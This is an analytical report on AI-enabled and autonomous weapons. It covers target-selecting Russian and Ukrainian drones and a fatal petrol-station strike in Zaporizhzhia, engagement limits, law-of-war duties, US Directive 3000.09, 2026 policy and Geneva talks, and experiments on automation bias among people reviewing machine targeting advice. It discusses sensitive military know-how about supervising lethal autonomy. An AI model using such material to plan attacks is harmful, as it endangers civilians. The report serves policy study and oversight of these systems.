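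Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. It may not have been the first case of one harming them, because CSIS's report on Russia says the V2U had already caused civilian casualties, which can include injuries. According to the report, seven V2Us left their planned mission in May 2025 after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, then circled and attacked. Observers inferred from the drones' movements why they changed course, so this account is less certain than one based on the drones' code would be.

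### Hit rates and scale of use

Most of the available numbers, including the accuracy gain reported by Breaking Defense (2025), concern drones whose pilots choose the target. The claim of mass use in the table's last row comes from Levytska (2026), *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, published three days before the petrol station strike.

| Weapon | Figure | Who supplies it |
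|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian piloted drones | 10–15% of most missions succeed; 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | Ukrainian operators interviewed by CSIS |
| Ukrainian drones with automatic final approach | Three or four times as likely to hit as piloted ones | Breaking Defense |
| Ukrainian drones with AI guidance, 2024 | 10,000 of nearly 2 million ordered | CSIS |
| Ukrainian drones with AI guidance, 2025 | At least half of purchases, as a goal | Bondar's estimate, in Breaking Defense |
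| Russian Molniya-2, September 2025 | About 2,200 launches | CSIS, from reports |
| Russian target-selecting Molniya, July 2026 | In use "en masse" in Zaporizhzhia | Serhii Beskrestnov, adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, in Levytska |

A success rate three or four times the ordinary one would be 30 to 60%, about what the best pilots achieve by hand. None of these rates comes from a controlled test, and units that receive better drones may also have better pilots. Ukraine's goal for 2025 would have meant about a million drones, but the goal doesn't show how many were delivered. The Molniya-2 figure counts all launches, whether or not they hit.

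Neither Russia nor Ukraine appears to have published a hit rate for drones that select their own targets. It is also unclear how many of these drones are in use. Beskrestnov spoke of mass use, but Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that he has also said autonomous target selection was in the early stages of combat testing in both countries. Both statements could be true if Russia was testing the drones in large numbers in one city.

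Ukraine has used such weapons too. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut in 2024 with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. This was a one-off test. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that Ukraine had more recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea. According to La Nación's *Rusia prueba en Ucrania drones con IA*, he said the tests caused no civilian casualties.

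Public knowledge of these weapons lags well behind their use. In March 2025 Bondar said in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that "killer robots" were not yet on the Ukrainian battlefield, but if the manufacturer's account is right, the Bakhmut test had already taken place.

### Supervision when nobody can intervene

Supervisors of a drone without a communications link can act only before launch and after impact. Before launch, they can set engagement limits, which restrict what the drone may attack, where, when and for how long.

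The choice of area probably matters most because it determines what the camera can see. An instruction to destroy everything may be tolerable over a trench line that civilians left long ago, but it would be disastrous over a town. The drone must also determine its position, which it can do without satellite navigation by comparing the ground below with stored images. If this method can be off by 200 metres, the programmed boundary must be at least 200 metres inside the area the commander considers safe to attack.

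A time limit is useful because the commander's knowledge of the area goes out of date. A drone that flies 40 kilometres at 25 metres a second arrives almost 27 minutes after launch. Even a check for civilians made at the moment of launch is that old when the search begins, and it gets older as the search continues.

Self-deactivation enforces these limits. The drone disarms its warhead if it leaves the area, runs out of time or finds no target on its list. The disarmed drone still has to come down somewhere, and the disarming mechanism has to work on a cheap aircraft that may already be damaged.

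It is difficult to review afterwards why a drone that never transmits chose its target. The explosion can destroy the pictures and scores that would explain the choice, and sending them home during the flight would give the enemy a signal to detect. A second drone can photograph what the first one hit. The photographs won't explain the choice, but a force can use them to decide whether to launch again. According to Meduza, Russia sent its drones at Zaporizhzhia in waves, so its commanders could have held back later waves until they knew what the earlier ones had done.

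Most of these limits would not have prevented the deaths on 6 July. The drone was flying to the place its operators had chosen, so a time limit or a boundary around the station would not have stopped it. If the software was set to find propane tanks, a stricter recognition threshold would only have made its identification of them more reliable. Removing tanks from the target list might still have left petrol pumps on it. Local air-defence officials say that Russia was aiming the test drones at both, as well as at military recruitment centres.

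A rule against using the drones over a city would have worked, but the people who chose the petrol station would have had to set it. A fuze that armed only when the drone had a clear path to its target might also have saved the three people by the wall. But if the same drone had flown slightly higher, it would have exploded beside the propane.

Some experts argue that weapons should have recognition software because a shell or an unguided bomb cannot detect what it will hit, whereas a drone with such software could abort its attack. Someone would have to program the conditions for aborting, such as a person within 50 metres of the target. Ukrainian officials have described what the Molniya's code was meant to attack, but it is unclear whether the code also contained any such condition.

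A pilot with working video might have steered around the building, but under the same orders would then have attacked the petrol station. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia therefore seem to have resulted more from the decision to attack a petrol station in a city than from the software's choice of a target there. A human decision does not by itself protect civilians either. Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) describes a drone in the city of Kherson that followed a 23-year-old woman on a bicycle for nearly 300 metres in September 2024, then dropped a munition that wounded her in the neck, leg and rib.

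The V2U attack of May 2025 is a better case for engagement limits. If CSIS is right, the drones left their planned mission and attacked something else. Warheads that disarmed outside the planned target area could have prevented that attack without radio contact with the drones.

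## What law and policy require of the human

The law of war places duties on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, and they must fulfil these duties in the time available. The law applies to the people who set a drone's limits before launch as well as to the officer who approves a single shot. No general rule requires a person to approve each attack or sets a minimum time for checking a target.

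### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at enemy fighters and military objectives. Under the rule of proportionality, they may not attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimise civilian harm. Attackers must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. They must complete these checks before launching a weapon that nobody can recall.

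Governments commonly define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Time pressure therefore affects how much checking the law requires.

The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but the Pentagon's Law of War Manual contains similar rules. Megan Ezekannagha applies the manual to counterfire in the second part of the Lieber Institute analysis. The manual also requires decision-makers to assess the available information in good faith. Commanders do not break this rule merely because information they assessed in good faith later proves wrong, but they may break it if they ignore relevant information within easy reach.

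### What to check when a radar shows only a firing position

If a radar reports that a howitzer has just fired from the edge of a village, the commander does not have to decide whether the gun is a military objective, because enemy artillery always is. But the commander must still consider whether the gun will be there when return fire lands, what else is nearby, and how much civilian harm the chosen weapon would cause.

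The manual lists possible precautions, such as reviewing how reliable the information is, comparing the position with no-strike lists, and getting a camera onto the target. The counterfire time budget determines which of these are feasible. In the best case, a staff has up to a minute for further checks if the enemy leaves after three minutes, and seven to eight if the enemy leaves after ten. In an invented example where the nearest drone is five minutes away, this gives:

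| Check | Enemy leaves after 3 minutes | Enemy leaves after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the position with the no-strike list | Feasible if the list is already loaded | Feasible |
| Check the age and accuracy of the radar report | Feasible | Feasible |
| Read earlier intelligence about the place | Feasible only if software finds it at once | Feasible |
| Send the drone to look | Not feasible | Feasible |

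Ezekannagha concludes that the law allows commanders to take fewer precautions in reactive counterfire if they act in good faith. It requires more in proactive counterfire, where the enemy has not yet fired and there is usually more time.

An attack can still be unlawful when a further check isn't feasible. Suppose the commander knows that a crowded clinic stands 80 metres from the gun's firing position and that the only available weapon would probably hit both. The commander must still weigh the expected deaths against the advantage of silencing one gun. If the gun has probably left, the expected advantage is smaller, but the danger to the clinic is the same.

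Better software raises the standard in practice, although no rule obliges an army to buy it. Suppose the enemy stays for ten minutes, the rocket's flight takes one, clearance takes five and the other steps take two. That leaves two minutes, which is not enough for the drone to arrive. If new software cuts clearance to one minute, six minutes remain, and the commander can no longer say that there was no time to look. The commander may still have a reason not to wait, for example if the howitzer is shelling friendly troops, but must weigh that danger against the value of looking first.

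Ezekannagha goes further, arguing that commanders must learn how such systems work and fit them properly into their procedures, or they will fall short of the good-faith rule. They need not accept every recommendation, and Ezekannagha sees the greatest legal risk when a commander treats a recommendation as if it had already settled whether the attack is proportionate.

### Who is responsible when software recommends the target

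The duties fall on people whatever tool they use. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official likewise placed responsibility for the lawful use of AI on the operator and the chain of command. An officer therefore can't escape responsibility by blaming the software, but this principle doesn't specify which person in the chain is responsible. The last person to approve a target may have had the least chance to discover that a database was wrong.

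Ezekannagha recommends that units name someone at each headquarters to manage the system, check its databases on a schedule, and specify who may change a no-strike list or the settings for estimating civilian harm. If a force builds legal judgments into its software and then neglects the settings, it can break the law systematically even if each commander acts in good faith. The outdated record behind the Minab strike shows the danger of such neglect.

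Operators must also be able to edit or override the fire orders that software prepares. Otherwise, Ezekannagha argues, the system effectively makes the legal determination even if a person formally authorises the shot.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that the weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate".

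The phrase does not require a person to approve each attack. The directive defines an autonomous weapon much as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does, as one that can choose and attack targets on its own, and sets out how such a weapon can be approved. When the current version appeared, Breaking Defense quoted an explanation that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The official quoted by NOTUS also said that an operator had always been in the loop under the directive, but the text doesn't support that.

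The directive does contain substantial safeguards. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request operator input. It must pass realistic tests against an adaptive enemy, and trained operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions on and off. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

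The requirement for these senior reviews depends on the weapon's intended use. Applied to systems like those already described, the directive's definitions give these results:

| System | How the directive treats it | Senior reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that follows a truck its operator chose | Semi-autonomous weapon | Not required |
| Battery defending a staffed base that fires at incoming missiles unless an operator stops it | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Not required |
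| Drone that searches an area and chooses a truck to destroy | Autonomous weapon | Required before development and before fielding |
| Separate software that only recommends targets | Not a weapon system | Outside the directive |

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon has to select individual targets or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks. A drone set to attack any tank of a given model counts as autonomous because that category is too broad.

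The defensive exemption covers weapons aimed at equipment, such as missiles, when an operator can intervene and the attack is urgent or too large to handle one target at a time. The exemption depends on the weapon's intended target, but a system defending against missiles can still kill aircrew by mistake, as the Patriot shootdowns showed.

The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions and unarmed vehicles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers, in a provision that AGORA lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

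Software that recommends targets falls largely outside the directive. If it is a separate program, like Maven, the directive excludes it because it is not a weapon. If it is part of a weapon, finding and ranking possible targets still counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects the ones to attack. Both rules make sense if the operator really judges the recommendation. But it is odd that a program that helps prepare a thousand targets needs no senior review under this directive when a drone that picks one truck by itself needs two. The law of war and the Pentagon's other policies still apply to the program's users.

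### Attempts to change the directive in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but there was no public report of a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best available guide to the policy.

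In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed revision could weaken testing and lead to friendly fire. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by software that recommends targets. He also raised the possibility that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing an incident to get an allied country to restrict American access to its bases.

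The House version of the annual defence bill would close the gap for recommendation software. It would direct the Pentagon to cover AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions on using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". He said that in conventional planning groups, people with different expertise check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its plan.

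The Senate committee's version is more specific about human control. It would require a way to intervene in or stop the system, enough data for the people monitoring it, and records of how it selected targets, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also create a register of failures and near misses. Such records would help investigators tell a real review from a nominal one. But the bill relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check the systems, and the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the final bill's future as uncertain in mid-November.

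Military planning is moving towards more automation. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, American targeting doctrine revised in April describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is on-the-loop control. The doctrine also says that future wars may require completely autonomous systems, though it acknowledges serious moral and legal problems. The Pentagon responded that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true if the doctrine describes the future and the Pentagon's response describes current practice.

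National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Army issued an order on 1 October to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires" by the 2028 fiscal year. Neither that term nor "autonomous sensor-to-shooter", from the Army's earlier plan, indicates by itself whether a person would approve each shot.

### Britain and other countries

Britain has ratified Additional Protocol I, so Article 57 binds it directly. Its 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Real-time supervision or limits set on the system in advance can satisfy this requirement, so British policy doesn't require a person to approve every attack either.

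Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review set out plans for a Digital Targeting Web to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces by 2027. In *Autonomous military targeting*, published by the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticises Britain's plans because of concerns about human control and the risk of civilian casualties, and criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry would find it hard to tell whether faster targeting causes more mistakes or whether the people approving targets catch them.

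No treaty deals specifically with lethal autonomous weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires countries that have joined the protocol to review the legality of new weapons, but each country carries out its own reviews. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. According to Outlook India, China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that weapons must remain under human control, but this policy statement is not an enforceable international rule.

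### The text agreed in Geneva in September 2026

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Decisions require consensus, so one country can block an agreement. A group of government experts spent three years preparing elements for new rules and adopted a non-binding text on the night of 4 to 5 September.

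The text describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator, causing loss of life. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the parts need only be "operating together". Earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated, which would have excluded a weather station that sends useful but unnecessary data to a missile battery.

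The chair of the talks said the new wording had the same meaning. Sari doubts this, because in a network the sensor that finds a target and the software that checks it may change from one attack to the next. Targeting software that can send data to an autonomous weapon might then count as part of that weapon and need a legal review. The definition still would not cover an artillery network in which an officer approves each shot, however little time the officer has.

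The text affirms that lawful use requires human control and judgment, and it restricts systems that cannot comply with the law. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened it. The final version drops references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of weapons, as well as the statement that systems should be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The last deletion matters for supervision because an operator can hardly judge a recommendation without some idea of how the system produced it and how often it is wrong.

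The United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgment, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Delegates also disagreed about when a person must exercise it. Israel wanted to delete a reference to the "moment of engagement". Its delegate argued, in a United Nations transcript, that people have already made the critical judgment once they have determined the specific target. Britain and the United States proposed other wording about the timing or circumstances of an attack.

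Israel's argument is reasonable for an artillery mission. An officer who has carefully chosen a howitzer as the target doesn't need to choose it again while the shell is in the air. The argument is weaker when software proposed the target and a person approved it after a brief look, because the person may not have determined anything. It also doesn't account for civilians who may arrive if hours pass between the decision and the attack. Article 57 already requires attackers to cancel if such a change becomes apparent, but somebody has to be watching to notice it.

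### The November review conference

The treaty's members met again from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the September text. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Around 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

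Early on 21 November, the conference agreed on a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a binding protocol remains possible. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. The month before, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations.

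The mandate now requires the group to produce an instrument rather than hold another round of open discussion, but does not guarantee that it will be binding. The countries that opposed a treaty in November include major users and developers of military AI, and they can still block a binding instrument under the consensus rule.

### Approval of every attack

The best reason to require a person to approve each attack is that they can notice facts nobody anticipated. If a bus stops beside a targeted howitzer, the expected civilian harm rises, and an officer watching the target can call off the shot. The requirement also makes a particular person answerable for each attack.

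But a person can approve attacks without judging them. The officer who spent about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender met a formal requirement for human approval, as did the commanders who bypassed the warnings before Minab. A rule that requires only approval would not have prevented either case. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) goes further, proposing a ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control and a requirement that the people responsible for a system can predict and explain its effects.

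Human approval can be nominal, which is a strong reason not to rely on it alone, but not a reason to abolish it. In April 2003, Patriot officers who had a little more time refused to fire on a friendly jet. Nobody could refuse if the approval step were removed, while a force that keeps it can give its officers more time or better information. The requirement is most useful when there is time for a real check, as there usually is for buildings and other fixed targets.

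### Limits set in advance

Supporters of advance limits argue that people often judge better before an engagement than during it. A commander can spend an hour studying an area with a lawyer and an intelligence officer, then restrict the weapon to certain targets for a short period. An operator with five seconds to veto a missile launch has no time to do this. Advance limits also work when jamming cuts the link to a drone.

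The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) listed limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. The ICRC (2026) wants to go further by banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to objects that are military by nature. Those weapons could target a howitzer but not a civilian building that enemy soldiers are temporarily using, because somebody has to establish how the building is being used at the time.

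Commanders can also set limits without much thought. One might authorise a drone to search 100 square kilometres for two hours, while another allows one square kilometre for ten minutes. Multiplying area by time, the first limit is 1,200 times as large as the second. Both commanders have set limits, but the first can know very little about who will be in the area during the search. Even a narrow limit does not help if the target was a bad choice, like the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

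Limits set in advance are a convincing form of control when they are narrow enough for the commander to foresee what the weapon is likely to hit. The broader the limits, the less the commander knows about what is being approved, and the closer the approval comes to a formality.

### Faster automation where delay costs lives

People can also die while a check is under way. If an enemy howitzer is firing four rounds a minute at a friendly platoon, it can fire eight more during a two-minute check. In a September 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo also sets a goal of completing legal reviews of such weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, but it does not change the rules for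 operational use.

Supporters of automation can argue that if an operator accepts every recommendation, this nominal approval delays the shot without making it safer. It would then be more honest, on this argument, to treat the system as automatic and test whether the software is accurate enough to work alone. Software can also make an attack safer, and Ezekannagha suggests that using a tool like ASTARTE to understand the airspace can itself be a feasible precaution.

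The argument for removing human approval to save time is strong for a missile about to hit a ship, when seconds may decide whether the crew survives. It is weaker for counterfire, because a quick reply saves nobody if the howitzer has already left and the shells hit a house. It hardly applies to a fixed building that poses no immediate threat, where delay mainly slows the campaign. Even for urgent threats, the argument depends on evidence about the software's errors in realistic conditions. An operator's habit of approving every recommendation is not evidence that the recommendations are right, only that the human check is weak.

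## Experiments on people who supervise automated advice

A reviewer who approves almost every recommendation may be careless, or almost all the recommendations may be right. Records from real operations rarely show which is true, because nobody knows how many of the approved targets were wrong. In an experiment, researchers know the right answers and control when the advice is wrong, so they can measure both automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias is relying too much on automated advice, and algorithm aversion is rejecting an algorithm's advice even though it is right or more reliable than one's own judgment.

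### West Point cadets and the general public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were all 25 or younger and had attended university. The members of the public did the task in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had to compare three features with a guide: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice labeled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers randomized whether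 this advice was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could still check the advice against the picture. Members of the public changed their answer to follow wrong advice in 9.0% of these rounds, and cadets did so in 3.9%. The rounds counted include those with correct advice. In a second analysis, limited to rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and views of AI, the estimates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. On both measures, the cadets switched to wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

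Algorithm aversion hardly differed between the public (45.1%) and the cadets (44.4%), but both figures are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say the analysis covers rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but it seems to include nearly every easy round with AI advice. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easy rounds each should have received it about 524 times, and the analysis contains 516 rounds. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, received advice that agreed, and kept the answer would count as having rejected good advice. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in a first answer, so the study is much better evidence about automation bias than about aversion.

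The comparison also can't show that military training made the difference. West Point selects its students, more of these cadets had studied science or engineering, and three years of public exposure to AI separated the two surveys. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52%, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have a good reason to take advice. The adjusted analysis accounts for practice scores and still shows a gap, so skill at the task is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

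The researchers also varied how they described the adviser. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser, human or AI, had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training", and in 4.6% when it was still being tested. The public responded almost equally to both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a tested adviser would be sensible in real life, but in the experiment the "tested" adviser's advice was no more likely to be right. Heeding such a label protects people better only if the testing was real and covered the conditions they face.

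### The nine-country experiment

The public sample came from a larger experiment in which 9,000 adults did the same task (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*). They changed their answers after 23% of the recommendations. The researchers also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most.

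Horowitz and Kahn attribute the curve to the overconfidence that a little knowledge produces. In their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little overestimate it, and those who know a lot recognise its limits. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show that a course in AI would move a particular soldier along the curve. Switching was also not always a mistake, since half of the advice was right.

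Participants' confidence in their own skill also affected how often they switched. Those who had failed every practice round switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. Participants also switched more often in harder rounds. Horowitz and Kahn argued that ordinary adults could stand in for the junior military staff who would do this task, because neither group had an obvious advantage. The later results for cadets weaken that argument.

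### Where the idea came from

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and her colleagues did much of the founding work in the 1990s. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions. The researchers told this group that the aid could fail but the gauges and map were always right.

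On six of the 100 events, the aid gave no alert. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Psychologists call this an omission error, in which a person fails to act because the automation raised no alarm. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions (65%), and almost a quarter of the students followed all six. Following such an instruction is a commission error, the only one of the two kinds that the West Point experiment could measure.

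The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when the aid was right 94% of the time. Many nevertheless felt that it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges, and those who felt this most strongly made more errors of both kinds. The aid still improved overall performance, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to 89. An armed force that looked only at the average would judge the aid a success and might not notice that its operators had largely stopped catching the aid's failures.

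Professional pilots can make the same mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator trial in which a display falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Almost all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the message alone would not have justified doing so.

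Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, and gave some of them training about automation bias. Pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events the aid did not announce (omission errors) and to follow its wrong instructions (commission errors). The training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A plausible reason is that a trained person can check a wrong instruction but has no cue to check when the aid is silent.

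Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies human control of automated systems, worked with a colleague to plan an interface for the Navy's Tactical Tomahawk missile. They tested a simple version of a decision aid and found a potential for automation bias. They concluded that designers should identify which decisions they should not automate, as well as which they can.

### Time pressure and workload

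People under time pressure are usually expected to rely more on automation to cope with the extra work. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues started from this hypothesis in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, a study of planners matching missiles to missions. Other experiments have found both more and less reliance under time pressure.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images had a time limit. The AI improved performance overall, but in about 7% of cases a wrong AI estimate led specialists to change an answer they had previously got right. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger, because people in a hurry moved further towards the AI's number,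 but it did not make them more frequent. More experienced specialists relied on the AI less.

Researchers often measure this movement with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an officer expects a strike to harm ten civilians, the software estimates two, and the officer settles on six. The officer has moved halfway towards the software's estimate, giving it a weight of (6 − 10) ÷ (2 − 10) = 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate had almost as much influence as the specialist's own. Moving halfway is reasonable if the two estimates are equally good and independent, but dangerous if the software's number is based on an old population map. Someone reading a record that the officer "considered" the estimate could not tell which was the case.

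Fire support staff also have to divide their attention among several tasks. Cummings and colleagues report an experiment in which operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk missiles in flight and could redirect them to new targets. Performance and awareness of the situation fell significantly with 16 missiles, whether new targets appeared every two minutes or every four. The researchers note a similar limit in studies of air traffic control. The result shows that people can become overloaded even when automation does all the steering, but 16 should not be treated as a general limit, because a missile that needs no attention is less work than a target nomination that needs investigation.

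### Explanations and confidence scores

Designers often show reviewers why the software made a recommendation or how confident it is. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found the most effective designs get users to check the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation such as "vehicle shape matches launcher" may sound convincing without giving the reviewer any new evidence that the vehicle is a launcher.

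A numerical score is useful if it is calibrated, which means that about 90 of every 100 nominations with a 90% score are right. Even then, users can't tell from the score which ten are wrong, and the score is reliable only in conditions similar to the test conditions. In the West Point comparison, the public's indifference to the "tested" label suggests that some users would ignore a score. The cadets' response suggests that others would follow it even if it carried no information.

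### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, becomes harder to maintain as software improves. A reviewer who has just approved 200 correct nominations has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. A 2016 research review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

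Reviewers also get less practice at catching errors when errors are rarer. Someone who reviews 60 nominations a day will see about one error a day if 2% are wrong, but only one roughly every 17 days if 0.1% are wrong. If they miss one, they may never find out, since armies do not always assess a strike afterwards.

Better software can still reduce the number of errors that get through. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of errors when 10% of nominations are wrong, but only 50% when 2% are wrong. Of 1,000 nominations, 30 errors get through in the first case and 10 in the second. But a commander may wrongly continue to count on the 70% catch rate after the software has improved.

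### What a review catches and what it costs

Take the second case in more detail. Of 1,000 nominations, 20 are wrong and 980 are sound. If the reviewers catch half of the errors and wrongly reject 5% of the sound targets:

20 × 0.5 = 10 wrong targets approved

980 × 0.05 = 49 sound targets rejected

The review halves the number of wrong strikes, but 49 of its 59 rejections stop legitimate attacks. A commander who examined the rejections would see this and might tell the reviewers to be less cautious. Ten of the 941 approvals are also wrong, but these would be much harder to find.

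The next table compares these reviewers with two other invented groups, who have the same information but are quicker or slower to reject a target.

| Reviewers | Wrong targets approved | Sound targets rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting: catch 20% of errors, reject 1% of sound targets | 16 | 10 |
| Original example: catch 50%, reject 5% | 10 | 49 |
| Suspicious: catch 80%, reject 15% | 4 | 147 |

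This is why a remedy for automation bias can increase algorithm aversion. If training only makes the original reviewers more suspicious, they stop six more wrong strikes but reject 98 more sound targets. A campaign to build trust in the software would have the opposite effect. If an experiment reports only how often people follow wrong advice, readers can't tell better judgment from general suspicion.

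How readily supervisors should reject automated advice depends on the consequences of a mistake. Rejecting a bridge as a target may delay the strike by only a day, because the bridge will still be there tomorrow, while approving a school by mistake can kill more than a hundred people. Rejecting a howitzer that is shelling a platoon may lead to soldiers' deaths. Dismissing correct information can also lead directly to a wrongful attack, as it did on USS Vincennes.

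Reviewers can reduce both errors if they get better at telling right advice from wrong. The cadets may have done this, since they followed wrong advice less often and did not appear to reject more good advice, but the measure of aversion is doubtful. Better evidence can also help. If a new photograph let the original reviewers catch 80% of the wrong targets while still rejecting 5% of the sound ones, only four wrong targets would get through, and 49 sound targets would still be lost.

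### When the reviewer sees only the system's data

A catch rate of 50% assumes that reviewers can see signs of many of the errors. The calculation has two parts:

errors caught = errors × share visible to the reviewer × share of visible errors noticed

Reviewers who notice two-thirds of visible errors catch ten of the 20 errors if 15 are visible, but only two if three are visible. If the screen shows only the data that misled the software, careful checking catches none, even if reviewers spend an hour on each target instead of a minute. Rejecting 5% of all nominations would still remove one wrong target on average, but only by chance.

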